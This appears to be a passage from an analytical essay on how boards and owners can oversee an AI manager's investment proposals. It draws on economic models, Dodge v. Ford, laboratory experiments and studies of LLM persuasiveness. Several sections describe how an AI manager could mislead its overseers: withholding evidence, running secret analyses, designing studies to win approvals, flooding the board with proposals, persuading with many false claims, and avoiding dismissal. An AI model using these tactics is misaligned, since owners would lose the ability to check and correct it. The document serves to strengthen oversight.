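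In the simplest version of the model, β equals α, which is 0.4 in the example. This is below *e*, which is 0.9, so the manager keeps his knowledge to himself. A manager who almost always knows which project is best will help the board only if their interests are almost identical. A manager who knows more is therefore less willing to explain, and he can keep the board ignorant without telling it anything false. An AI manager might do the same by giving the board complete records without indicating which ones matter.

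Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole considered a product that will soon be obsolete, so each month the board spends investigating loses a month of profit. The board investigates less when the product has less time left, and approves at once if it trusts the manager enough. An AI management that dealt in opportunities lasting a few hours would in practice decide on all of them. A board could set a spending limit for urgent proposals and refuse any that exceed it.

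Divided ownership can also weaken oversight. When several owners share a project's returns, each gets only part of the gain from investigating it and may leave the work to the others. The shareholders of a large listed company may therefore have had a low *E* long before AI arrived.

### What courts will review

Shareholders who think a board is approving bad investments can sue, but American courts rarely overrule the directors. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The court leaves the decision alone unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, for example by proving fraud or a conflict of interest.

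The idea already appeared in a New Jersey judgment that Ostrander (1919) quoted in his opinion for Michigan's highest court in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*. Under that judgment, the directors' decision on how to use a company's gains is final if they made it honestly, "though the result may show that it was injudicious".

A court in this position is much like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal. It knows less about the business than the directors do and might replace a reasonable decision with a worse one. The exceptions for fraud and conflicts of interest roughly match the cases where α is likely to be negative.

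The rule requires directors to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute presentation by the chief executive. Delaware soon allowed companies to protect directors from paying damages for such carelessness. Even without that protection, a court mainly examines how the directors reached their decision. A board can read every paper and question the manager for a whole day, yet still not know whether a project is worth its cost.

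### Ford's cash

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) is a famous exception to this deference and concerned almost exactly Jensen's problem. John and Horace Dodge owned a tenth of the Ford Motor Company. Henry Ford owned 58% and, according to the Dodges, completely controlled the board. The company paid $41 million in special dividends between December 1911 and October 1915, then announced that it would stop paying them and would reinvest its profits, apart from a regular dividend of $1.2 million a year.

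In the year to July 1916 the company made a profit of almost $60 million. It had $52.6 million in cash and $1.3 million in municipal bonds, against total liabilities of $18.1 million. The regular dividend was 60% a year of the official capital stock of $2 million. The Dodges pointed out that this was only a little over 1% of what shareholders had in the business, because the company also had a surplus of $112 million. They asked the board to pay out at least half of the accumulated cash.

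Ford wanted to roughly double the size of the factory, build a plant to smelt iron ore, and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The Dodges calculated that the price cut would cost $40 million in revenue on 500,000 cars. The forecast for the smelter came from Ford himself, who claimed it would halve the cost of iron. Ostrander worked this out as a saving of nine or ten dollars a car, or $7.2 million to $8 million a year at the planned output of 800,000 cars. Nobody had used the process commercially, so the judges had no record to compare with Ford's estimate.

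As Kawaguchi recounts, the trial court ordered a dividend and barred the company from building the smelting plant. The Supreme Court upheld the dividend, of about $19.3 million, but refused to stop the expansion. It reasoned that judges are not business experts and could not reliably estimate what the larger business would earn. It could still order the dividend because the company had enough cash to pay it and carry out the whole plan. Ford would spend the money for the expansion over a long period, and sales brought in more cash every day.

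The court therefore enforced a payout without deciding whether the investments were good. But its method depended on the firm having more cash than its plans required, and an AI management could easily produce enough plans to use up such a surplus. If Ford had presented the court with another $20 million of urgent and apparently profitable projects, the Dodges would have had a much weaker case.

Ford also weakened his case by being open about his aims. He said publicly that his ambition was "to employ still more men". According to the Dodges, he also told them that shareholders had already received more than they had put in and were entitled only to the regular dividend. Kawaguchi cites the law professor Todd Henderson's view that Ford's testimony was among the worst any corporate defendant has given. An AI management that described every project as a way to make money for shareholders would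 give a court far less to object to.

It isn't clear that the Dodges were right about the investments. Roe (2021) notes that the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for its new factory on the River Rouge, reportedly the largest in the world when finished. If that factory was worth its cost, some of the cash that looked idle in 1916 was not free cash flow in Jensen's sense.

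Blocking one project would not have forced the company to pay out the money. During the lawsuit, a temporary injunction stopped the company from spending its accumulated cash on the smelter. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan observed in *Kales v. Woodworth* (1927) that the company could still use that cash in its ordinary business, even to cover losses. Only the order to pay a dividend removed money from the managers' control.

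### Chief executives with AI advisers

Boards depend heavily on what chief executives choose to tell them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a model in which access to AI advice makes this information harder to obtain. A chief executive finds a possible deal and then learns whether she can assess it herself. If she can't, she can ask the board for help. The directors give good advice, but asking reveals a weakness, and a tough board will replace her. Shareholders influence how likely the board is to be tough by choosing more or less independent directors.

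Let *T* be the chance that the board is tough, *J* the value to the chief executive of keeping her job, and *w* her bonus if the deal succeeds. The board finds the right answer with probability *p*, and an AI adviser that she can consult in private finds it with probability *q*. She asks the board only if

*T*·*J* ≤ (*p* − *q*)·*w*.

The left side is her expected loss from dismissal, and the right side is the extra bonus she expects from better advice.

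Ferreira and Li illustrate the model with numbers, multiplied here by 1,000 for readability. A successful deal is worth 1,000 to the firm, finding it costs the chief executive 20 in effort, and her job is worth 48 to her. The board finds the right answer 60% of the time. Without AI, shareholders do best with a bonus of 40 and a board that has a 50% chance of being tough. Asking for help then lowers the expected value of her job by 24 and raises her expected bonus by 24, which is just enough to make her ask.

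Now suppose an AI adviser can solve 20% of the problems she cannot. The best bonus falls to about 33, and the chance of a tough board must fall to about 28%, or she will stop asking. She is no better off, because the lower pay cancels the greater job security. The firm is worse off because it keeps weak chief executives more often.

In this model the chief executive still goes to the board when she needs help. Her access to the AI harms the firm even if she never uses its advice, because shareholders have to accept weaker oversight to keep her talking to the directors. An AI that improves her own skills also leads to a friendlier board, but the firm gains overall because she makes better decisions.

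Ferreira and Li also let the board use AI. If AI raised the directors' success rate by the same 20 percentage points, from 60% to 80%, the chance of a tough board could recover only to about 42%. It could return to 50% only if the directors' success rate reached 92%. Matching the AI adviser's improvement isn't enough because the chief executive's bonus is now smaller, so she has less to gain from good advice.

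In the model, using AI to discover deals the chief executive has not mentioned doesn't help. Shareholders have already made the board friendly enough for her to disclose them, so she neither gains nor loses if the directors find out first. Ferreira and Li add that the result would change if the board could get verifiable evidence that she had withheld information and make her contract depend on it.

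In an article for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Ferreira doubts that directors will gain more from AI than chief executives will. Chief executives use it every day, while most independent directors work part-time. This seems right for human directors, although a board could hire full-time staff to use AI on its behalf.

The model assumes that the board gives better advice than the AI. If it doesn't, a chief executive who needs help never asks the board, and the directors learn nothing about the deal. AI systems that match professional forecasters make this assumption less safe, at least for problems that depend mostly on analysis. Directors may still know more about, for example, the personalities on the other side of a merger.

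The result may not fully carry over to a firm whose manager is an AI. The chief executive hides problems because she values her job. An AI manager that did not care about being replaced would have a *J* of zero, and the board could be as tough as it liked without losing information. But a system with a long-term growth target might have a reason to avoid dismissal, because a more cautious replacement could miss the target. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager withholds information even though nobody can fire him, because an informed board would choose a different project.

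### Directors who rely on an AI

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the decision whether and how to use AI as part of the board's responsibility for strategy. The directors' duty to act in the company's best interests is broad enough to cover decisions about new technology, but shareholders and courts rarely enforce it. The paper is mainly about employees who may lose their jobs to AI, and directors cannot tell from its general principle how much testing an AI's investment proposal needs.

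The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. Directors may take advice from an AI, but a board that adopted its recommendations automatically would have trouble showing that it had exercised its own judgment. It would have a stronger case if it knew the system's objective, questioned the main assumptions behind large proposals, and recorded why it agreed.

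Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers and employees, or on outside experts the company selected with reasonable care. The law was written with human advisers in mind, and how far it covers a recommendation that comes directly from an AI is uncertain. A cautious board might therefore ask a qualified employee to review the recommendation and sign it. If the employee can't assess it either, the signature may help the directors in court, but the AI still has real authority over the investment.

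Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, cites Katja Langenbucher's proposal that courts apply different levels of scrutiny to boards' use of AI in their decisions. Fagan expects the duties of loyalty and care to matter less if businesses become fully automated. Owners could write detailed instructions into the company's charter, and the remaining human manager would be more like a trustee looking after property. He recognises that such instructions work only where owners can specify the right decision in advance. They might suit his example of an automated newsletter, but a choice between a new factory and a dividend depends on events that nobody can list beforehand.

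For now, some directors use AI to get through long board papers and draft challenging questions for management. This could raise *E* at little cost, but it could also make directors think they understand more than they do. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in which people with access to an AI's answer largely stopped saying they didn't know. They answered more questions, got them right less often and became much more confident. Directors who make the same mistake could approve a project they would have refused if they had recognised how little they understood it.

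## How far a self-interested manager can persuade the owners

Owners who make no such mistakes still can't check the manager's estimates, but they know he wants to invest more than is good for them, and they discount his claims accordingly. Whether he can still get almost any reinvestment approved depends mainly on what he can show them. A study that careful owners can inspect persuades them much more than a bare assertion does, even if the manager designed the study.

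### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Much of an investment proposal is cheap talk, including most long-range growth forecasts. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when a speaker knows more than the listener and has a known bias, the speaker can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies.

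In the standard example, the best investment level for the owners is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which can stand for 0 to 100 million dollars. The manager knows the best level and wants to invest *b* more than that. The owners know *b* but not the best level. They listen to the manager and then choose the amount. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the amount invested and the amount it wanted.

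If *b* is 0.1, the manager wants an extra 10 million. If the owners took his figure at face value, he would add 10 million to it. If they subtracted 10 million to compensate, he would add 20 million instead, so they cannot rely on any exact figure he gives.

A vaguer claim can persuade the owners. Suppose the manager says only whether the best level is below or above 30 million. The owners invest 15 million if he says "below" and 65 million if he says "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. When the best level is 20 million, he wants 30 million, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he truthfully says "below". When it is 35 million, he wants 45 million and truthfully says "above". At exactly 30 million, he wants 40 million, which is 25 million from either amount, so he doesn't mind which he says. He doesn't exaggerate because he would get far more money than he wants.

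The dividing point *x* is the level at which the manager is indifferent between the two amounts:

*x* + *b* = ½[*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], so *x* = ½ − 2*b*.

At *b* = 0.25 the dividing point reaches zero, so the manager would say "above" whatever he knew. The owners then learn nothing and should invest 50 million. Three different claims can be credible only if *b* is below 1/12, or about 0.083.

The table shows the owners' typical error (the square root of the average squared error) when they use the most informative claims possible and when they let the manager decide.

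| Manager's bias (*b*) | Claims that can be credible | Typical error after talking (millions) | Typical error if the manager decides (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 12.6 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 17.6 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 24.7 | 20 |
| 0.25 | none | 28.9 | 25 |
| 0.30 | none | 28.9 | 30 |

When a manager is slightly biased, owners do better to let him choose than to question him and choose for themselves, because his answers convey much less than he knows. They would rather ignore him only in the last row.

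The manager doesn't get more money on average by talking. With a bias of 0.1, the owners invest 15 million 30% of the time and 65 million 70% of the time. The average is 50 million, the same as if they knew the truth. But they invest less accurately, so some good projects get too little money and some poor ones too much. The manager loses from this too, and would be better off if he could commit to being honest.

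This is a problem for the argument about AI management, because the manager in the model already knows everything relevant and the owners know only the range, so a larger informational advantage would not make him more persuasive. His credibility depends on how large his bias is compared with the owners' uncertainty. If the best level could be anywhere up to 200 million, the same bias of 10 million would be 0.05 of the range, and he could credibly make three claims instead of two. An AI management with a small bias could therefore be more useful to owners who know little than a strongly biased human would be to well-informed owners. But the owners need to know roughly how biased the AI is, and they may not know this about a new system.

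Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that an unreliable channel can improve communication. If each message has a 1 in 126 chance of being garbled, a manager with a bias of 0.1 can credibly make three claims, divided at 4 and 32 million. Owners who receive the lowest message allow for the chance that it is an error, so they invest a little more than they otherwise would. This makes a low report more acceptable to a manager who wants more investment. The owners' average squared error falls by only about 3%, though noise can also make some communication possible when the bias *b* is between 0.25 and 0.5.

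### When the owners can only say yes or no

Owners who can invest any amount can correct for a manager's exaggeration by investing less. When a board can only accept or reject a whole project, it can't make this correction, so a biased manager can get more projects approved than the owners would choose if they knew what he knows.

Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, modelled this decision. The manager sees an imperfect sign of whether a project is good or bad and makes a recommendation. He and the owners lose the same amount from a bad project, but he gains more from a good one, so he is willing to take bigger risks than they are.

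Suppose that 30 of every 100 projects are good, and that the owners gain 1 from a good project and lose 1 from a bad one. The manager sees a score between 0 and 1 for each project, and good projects tend to score higher. The probability density at score *s* is 2*s* for good projects and 2(1 − *s*) for bad ones. If the owners could see the scores, they would fund projects scoring at least 0.7. Out of every 100 projects, they would fund about 15 good ones and 6 bad ones, for a gain of about 9.

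A manager who gains 2 from a good project recommends every project that scores above about 0.54. If the owners follow his advice, they fund about 21 good projects and 15 bad ones, and gain about 6. That is less than 9, but more than the zero they would get by refusing everything. If he gains 3.5 from a good project, he recommends everything above 0.4, and half of his roughly 50 recommendations are bad, so the owners gain nothing on average. If he is any more biased than this, they should reject every project, as Garfagnini and colleagues found for managers with a large bias and projects that look poor at the outset.

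A recommendation is informative only because the manager also dislikes bad projects. If an AI manager scored on revenue recommended every project, careful owners would have to rely on their own view of how such projects usually turn out, and would take the cash if that view were unfavourable.

How far a manager can persuade the owners depends greatly on their initial view. Garfagnini and colleagues found that owners who would have funded a typical project without any advice should always follow the manager's recommendation. The owners of a firm with a long record of good investments would therefore readily fund its first bad ones.

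Large companies have long had trouble with division managers who oversell their projects. *Integration, Organizational Processes and Allocation of Resources* (Ozbas, 2003) quotes interviews from Joseph Bower's 1970 study of how companies choose projects. One interviewee said that "any manager worth having can produce numbers that will make a project look good". Another complained, "We're making 5% on all those 35% projects."

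In Ozbas's model, managers compete for a fixed budget over two periods, and headquarters trusts them less if their projects fall short. The less talented managers still exaggerate, because they have less to lose in the future. Managers exaggerate more when they have more rivals, because an honest manager with a mediocre project is then less likely to get any money. In the last period, every manager claims to have a good project, so headquarters learns nothing from the claims. An owner who runs a separate AI agent for each division and lets them compete for funds could recreate this problem. It could also arise if the owner plans to replace the system next year and the system's objective gives no weight to what happens afterwards.

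### Evidence that the manager holds back

A manager can sometimes support his claims with evidence the owners can check, such as a signed contract, an engineer's test results or a year of sales from a trial shop. He can't forge this evidence, but he can choose what to show them.

Being able to withhold evidence gives the manager little power if the owners know he has it. Suppose the evidence shows a project's value, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the owners assumed that a silent manager had an average project, worth 50, every manager with a project worth more than 50 would show the evidence. The owners would then infer that a silent manager's project was worth less than 50, or 25 on average. Managers with projects worth between 25 and 50 would now want to show their evidence, which would lower the owners' estimate again. This continues until only the worst project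 stays hidden.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives the example of a salesman whose buyers conclude that any product information he withholds must be unfavourable. Owners can reason the same way about a proposal that leaves out last year's sales. Sanford Grossman published a similar result in the same year.

The rule is weaker when the owners don't know whether the evidence exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release wouldn't harm the firm commercially. One explanation is that investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

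Suppose the manager in the example has evidence only half the time. Some silent managers then have no evidence, and their projects are worth 50 on average. The owners should value a silent manager's project at about 41, and a manager who has evidence hides it whenever it shows a value below that. If he has evidence 90% of the time, this cut-off falls to about 24, and at 99% it falls to about 9.

Greater knowledge therefore works against the manager by making silence more suspicious, as long as the information consists of records that the owners can check. A human manager can plausibly say that nobody has looked at the maintenance records, but an AI management can't if the owners know that it reads every record in the firm.

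An AI management could regain some of this leeway by running analyses in secret. If it values a factory in twenty ways and shows the owners only the most favourable result, that result may be genuine, but the owners can't ask for the other nineteen unless they know about them. A log of every analysis would help, provided the AI couldn't run analyses elsewhere without logging them.

Theoretical models of financial markets don't give owners a simple rule either. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), managers disclose only news that is good enough, even when investors have information of their own. When investors aren't sure whether the manager is informed, the firm's shares can trade above its expected cash flows.

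### Studies that the manager designs

A manager can also decide what evidence to produce. For example, he can choose where to open a trial shop, how long the trial lasts and what sales count as success. Even if the owners know all these choices and see the true result, the trial can still lead them to approve many bad projects.

Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrated this with a prosecutor and a judge in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In an investment version of their example, 30 of 100 proposed projects are good, but nobody yet knows which ones, not even the manager. The owners approve a project if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being good, so without more information they reject all 100. If a study identified every good project, the owners would approve 30.

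The manager does better with a less exact study. He designs one that passes all 30 good projects and also three sevenths of the 70 bad ones, which is another 30. Half of the 60 that pass are good, so the owners have just enough reason to approve each one. They know that he designed the study to get as many approvals as possible and that half of the projects they are funding are bad, but they still have no better way to use the result.

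He can't go any further. If the study passed 70 projects, only 30 of them could be good, and a pass would mean a 43% chance of success. The owners would then refuse. In general,

highest approval rate = share of good projects / confidence needed to approve,

up to a limit of 100%. With 30% and 50%, this gives 60%. If only 5% of proposals are good, the ceiling is 10%. The underlying rule is that the owners' average confidence after seeing the results has to equal their confidence before. A manager can raise their confidence in some projects only by lowering it in others.

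The 10% ceiling depends on the owners needing 50% confidence to approve a project. They need much less when success would pay many times the cost. Project C in the earlier example costs 30 million and pays 480 million if it succeeds, so it breaks even at a 6.25% chance of success. If a firm has 1,000 such projects and 50 of them will succeed, the ceiling is 5/6.25, or 80%. With a suitably designed study, the manager could win approval for 800 projects, including all 50 successes, and rational owners would have no reason to object. The claim that a manager could justify almost any reinvestment is therefore close to true for speculative investments.

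The owners don't lose money on average in either example. The 800 projects cost 24 billion and return 24 billion in present value, so the owners are as well off as if they had taken the cash, though they bear more risk if the projects succeed or fail together. The manager has used up the whole benefit of the information. A study that picked out only the 50 successes would have gained the owners 22.5 billion.

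This affects the argument about payout discipline. A manager facing rational owners can get the firm to keep a great deal of cash that it would otherwise have paid out, but he can't leave the owners worse off in expectation by doing so unless they are wrong about something.

The owners are most likely to be wrong about the share of proposals that are good. If they think it is 30% when it is really 5%, the same study passes 5 good projects and about 41 bad ones of every 100 proposals. The owners think each approved project has an even chance of being good, but only about one in nine is. An AI management could cause this error without altering any study, by generating many more weak proposals than its predecessor did. Owners who rely on an old estimate of the share of good proposals need to check whether it still holds.

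The result also assumes that the manager can't change or hide what the study finds. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines what happens when he sometimes can. The manager chooses the method an official body uses to prepare a report, but with some known probability he gets to dictate the report instead, and the reader can't tell when he has.

In the example with 30 good projects, a small chance of tampering doesn't reduce the number of approvals, because the manager can make the honest version of the study stricter so that a pass still means a 50% chance of success. This works as long as he can tamper no more than three sevenths of the time. Beyond that, tampering produces too many false passes even if the honest version passes no bad projects, so owners who know how often he can tamper should refuse every project.

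### Harder owners get better studies

The manager in the example gives the owners just enough information to win their approval, so owners who demand more confidence get a more informative study. If they insist on a 75% chance that a project is good, the study can pass at most 40 projects, of which 30 are good. If the owners gain 1 from each good project and lose 1 from each bad one, they gain 20 in total, compared with nothing when they accepted a 50% chance.

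The owners' threat to refuse a project without stronger evidence works only if they are willing to carry it out. Once a study shows that a project has a 60% chance of being good, refusing it costs them money, and a manager who expects them to give in will supply the weaker study. Gregor and Michaeli (2021), in *How CEO-Friendly Should Boards With Limited Attention Be?*, suggest that owners could address this by appointing directors who really are reluctant to approve projects.

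Their model has an empire-building chief executive and three types of project: those that are good for the firm, those that lose money but that she wants anyway, and those so bad that even she doesn't want them. The report that serves her best identifies the worst projects exactly but groups some or all of the moderately bad ones with the good ones. The board approves this whole group, so it funds every good project and some bad ones. An unfriendly board gets a more precise report and approves fewer projects, which earn more on average.

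The directors in this model can also investigate for themselves, at a cost. The chief executive would rather they didn't, because she can't control what they find. She therefore makes her report just informative enough that further investigation isn't worth the cost. The directors never investigate, but the report is better because they could. Cheaper analysis could therefore help a board by forcing the chief executive to reveal more to keep the directors from investigating.

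This result differs from that of Ferreira and Li, who found that shareholders may need a friendlier board to keep a chief executive talking, because the two models describe different situations. Ferreira and Li's chief executive decides whether to reveal a weakness that could cost her the job. In Gregor and Michaeli's model, she needs the board's approval and has to earn it with a report whose findings she can't alter. Cheap talk also becomes less informative as interests diverge. Toughness therefore helps owners most when they can make the manager commit to a study before anyone knows the result. If she is only going to make assertions, toughness may just lead her to tell them less.

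A manager may also prefer to know less about a project. In *Need to Know?*, Bijkerk, Delfgaauw and colleagues (2018) modelled an executive who wants outsiders to think well of a project but also wants a colleague inside the firm to make the right decision about it. If both hear the same message, exaggerating would mislead the colleague, so she exaggerates little or not at all and instead gathers less information, even when more is freely available. Owners would not detect this by checking only whether a manager's statements match the manager's data.

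### Honesty and trust in the laboratory

Real people don't follow these models exactly. Some managers are more honest than their interests would suggest, and some listeners are too trusting.

In *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001), participants played managers who knew the true cost of production and asked the firm for a budget. They could keep any money they didn't need, and nobody could check their figures. Many gave up money to report honestly or to exaggerate by less than they could have. In general, they didn't lie more when lying paid better.

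Honesty of this kind seems to depend on how people see the situation. In *The Effect of Honesty and Superior Authority on Budget Proposals* (2008), Rankin, Schwartz and Young varied whether a budget request included a factual statement about costs and whether the subordinate or the superior had the final say. When subordinates had the final say, they padded their requests less if they had to make a factual statement. When the superior could reject the request, the statement made no significant difference. This may be because people see a request that can be rejected as bargaining, and feel less obliged to be truthful when they bargain. If so, a board's right to refuse weakens one reason managers have to be honest, though it protects the owners in other ways.

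Senders in cheap-talk experiments are also more truthful than theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, by Cai and Wang, confirmed that people pass on less information as their interests diverge. But messages were consistently more informative, and receivers relied on them more, than the theory predicted. These two departures roughly cancelled out, so average earnings were close to the prediction.

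They might not cancel out with an AI. Owners used to fairly honest people would be trusting a system whose honesty may depend, as o3's did, on what it predicts its grader will reward. An AI trained to be very honest could deserve more trust than a human manager, but owners can't assume this from their experience with people.

Conscience may explain less of the participants' honesty than it seems to. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) found that the vast majority of truthful messages were also the ones that paid best, given what the senders believed about the recipients. A sender who expects to be believed will say something different from one who expects to be discounted. An AI manager that accurately predicted its owners' reactions could exploit their trust more consistently than these participants did.

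People also infer too little from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to reveal a fact they could not falsify. They revealed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones, and on average predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender stayed silent, unless they got repeated feedback. Owners get little feedback of this kind, because it may take years to learn from a factory's results whether the evidence left out of the proposal was important.

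The evidence on designed studies is a little more encouraging. In experiments that Frechette (2017) presented, senders learned to use their ability to commit to a way of reporting, and more demanding receivers got more information from them. Senders revealed more than the theory predicted when receivers could verify the information, and less when they couldn't.

### How persuasive language models are

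Language models can already change people's minds in conversation, sometimes more effectively than people can. In the experiment closest to an investment decision, reported in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for a quiz that paid participants for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader who tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding.

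Participants chose the answer that the AI model recommended about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for human persuaders. When the AI argued for correct answers, participants were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than people working alone. When it argued for wrong answers, they were 15.1 points less accurate, about twice the 7.8-point drop that human persuaders caused. This happened even though participants had a financial reason to be right. A rational listener who could ignore the persuader would not do worse on average, so this is direct evidence against the assumption in the economic models above that owners are careful.

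In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments on political opinions with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 issues. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model further for persuasion increased its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the listener made less difference.

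Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, many of which were false. The researchers checked 466,769 claims. When they instructed GPT-4o to focus on giving information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Methods that increased persuasion generally reduced accuracy. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since a model told to make up facts where useful made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Perhaps a model asked for many facts runs out of true ones, while the listener is impressed by the number.

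That pattern is a worry for boards because a proposal with 200 specific claims looks well researched, and directors with an afternoon to read it can check perhaps ten. Checking a random sample would use the time better than reading every page. If 38% of the claims were wrong, a random sample of ten would very probably include at least one error.

Studies disagree about how much knowing the listener helps a model persuade. Salvi and colleagues (*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When the model had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, its odds of increasing agreement were 81% higher than a human opponent's. Without the details it had no significant advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found much smaller benefits from personalisation. An AI management would have read its directors'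 questions, objections and past votes, so it would know them far better than the models in either experiment knew their listeners.

None of these participants was deciding how to invest a company's money. Most had a single conversation, often on a subject they had no reason to study, and they couldn't hire an adviser or wait a month. Directors can do both, and some know the industry well. A second AI arguing the other side might also remove much of the effect, but these experiments tested only one-sided advice. On the other hand, the models all date from early 2025 or before and are far less capable than those a firm would use now. A board would also deal with the same system for years, and might come to trust it after many sound recommendations about small matters.

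A small shift in opinion changes an investment decision only if the owners were already close to approving. Owners who needed 55% confidence to fund Projects B and C might approve after a small shift if they started at 50%, but would need a much larger one if they started at 10%. Points on an opinion scale are not the same as percentage points of confidence in a project, so we can't tell from the experiments how many decisions would change. But an AI management that kept records of its directors' reactions could learn which proposals were close to approval and focus its effort on those.

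## Checking investment claims with audits, rival experts and AI debate

Owners may not need to know as much as the manager if they can check what the manager tells them. The headquarters of large companies regularly face a similar problem, because division managers tend to understand their own projects better than headquarters does and to want more money than those projects justify. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) cites a survey in which more than 70% of finance chiefs said that division managers had better information about their businesses than headquarters did.

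### Spending limits and audits

*The Capital Budgeting Process, Incentives, and Information* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) explains common budgeting practices as a response to this problem. In its model, which Malenko (2011) summarises in *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets*, headquarters gives a manager a spending limit for a project. She can ask for more, but headquarters may then audit her request, and audits cost money. Harris and Raviv found that the firm can invest too little when capital is very productive and too much when it is not.

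Malenko works through a similar one-project case that shows where both errors come from. Suppose the manager enjoys spending and values each dollar of investment as much as 25 cents of pay. If she has a poor project and a generous limit, she will spend the whole limit unless headquarters pays her 25 cents for every dollar she leaves unspent. Cutting investment by a dollar therefore saves headquarters only 75 cents, so it lets her invest until the last dollar brings back 75 cents. Owners who could see the project would stop when the last dollar brought back a full dollar. A good project can get too little investment, because it could use more than the limit but headquarters won't pay for an audit unless the extra investment is worth more than the audit costs.

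For example, let a project's quality *q* lie between 0 and 1, and let an investment of *k* million in it be worth 10*q*√*k* million. The best investment for the owners is then 25*q*² million. If the limit is 16 million and an audit costs 0.25 million, audits pay for themselves only when *q* is at least 0.9.

| Quality of project | Best investment (millions) | What the firm invests (millions) |
|---|---|---|
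| 0.40 | 4 | 7.1 |
| 0.60 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.85 | 18.1 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 22.6 | 22.6, after an audit |

The firm puts too much into the two worst projects and too little into the one just below the audit threshold. Headquarters accepts these errors because the extra pay or audits needed to remove them would cost more than the errors do.

Paying the manager for unspent money is a problem if the manager is an AI system that has no use for pay. Owners could add 25 cents to its score for every dollar it leaves unspent, but if they knew its bias precisely enough to set that figure, they could correct the score directly. If they do neither, the system spends the full 16 million on the project of quality 0.4, which is then worth exactly what it cost instead of 4 million more than its cost.

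### A spending account

When a manager will have more projects next year, headquarters can also restrain her with a spending account. In Malenko's main model, projects arrive at random and only the manager sees them. Headquarters gives her an account that refills over time, and she can spend the money as she likes. Spending now leaves her less to spend later, so she gains nothing by wasting money on a poor project. Malenko sets the refill rate to match her impatience, which makes her indifferent between spending now and later, and so willing to divide the money as headquarters prefers.

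For large projects, the manager can instead send the project to headquarters by claiming that it deserves more than a set amount. Headquarters then audits it. If the claim is true, headquarters pays for the whole project and leaves her account alone. If it's false, headquarters empties the account. She therefore sends only projects that deserve more than the set amount.

The threshold exists because an audit costs the same whatever the project's size, while going without one costs more as the project gets bigger. If the account holds 20 million, a 2 million project leaves plenty for later ones, but a 15 million project leaves only 5 million, and the manager may then have to turn down several good projects. Above some size, an audit is cheaper than using up so much of the account, so headquarters should audit large projects even when the account could cover them. The manager has no reason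 to avoid an audit by splitting a good large project into small pieces, because every piece would come out of her account.

In Malenko's numerical examples, the threshold rises when audits cost more. Headquarters would check everything if audits were free and rely on the account alone if they were impossible. Malenko mentions an Indian textile plant whose manager needs approval for even very minor spending from a supervisor who lives next door.

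In a survey of 115 firms cited by Malenko, 97% required central approval for investments above a set size, while divisions made about 40% of capital spending without that approval. Using a two-period model in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, Siemroth (2023) found that it is usually best to audit only sufficiently large spending and to let the manager carry over at least part of any unused budget.

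A spending account would also protect owners from an AI manager that floods them with proposals. A hundred small proposals would empty the account sooner than ten, without bringing in any more money. This works only if the manager's objective gives weight to later projects, since otherwise emptying the account wouldn't deter the manager.

Even with the account, large projects still have to be audited, and the basic model assumes that an audit always reveals a project's quality. Malenko adds a cheaper audit that sometimes reveals nothing. When it fails, headquarters still pays for the smaller projects checked this way, but makes the manager pay part of the cost of the larger ones from her account, because she has more to gain by lying about them. This helps when everyone knows how often audits fail. Owners who ask an AI system to audit another AI system's factory proposal don't know how often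 the audit will fail, so the next question is how well such checks work.

### One adviser or two

Researchers distinguish two ways people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers. A board that hears only from its AI management is like the judge in consultancy. It could create a debate by hiring a rival AI to argue against management's proposal.

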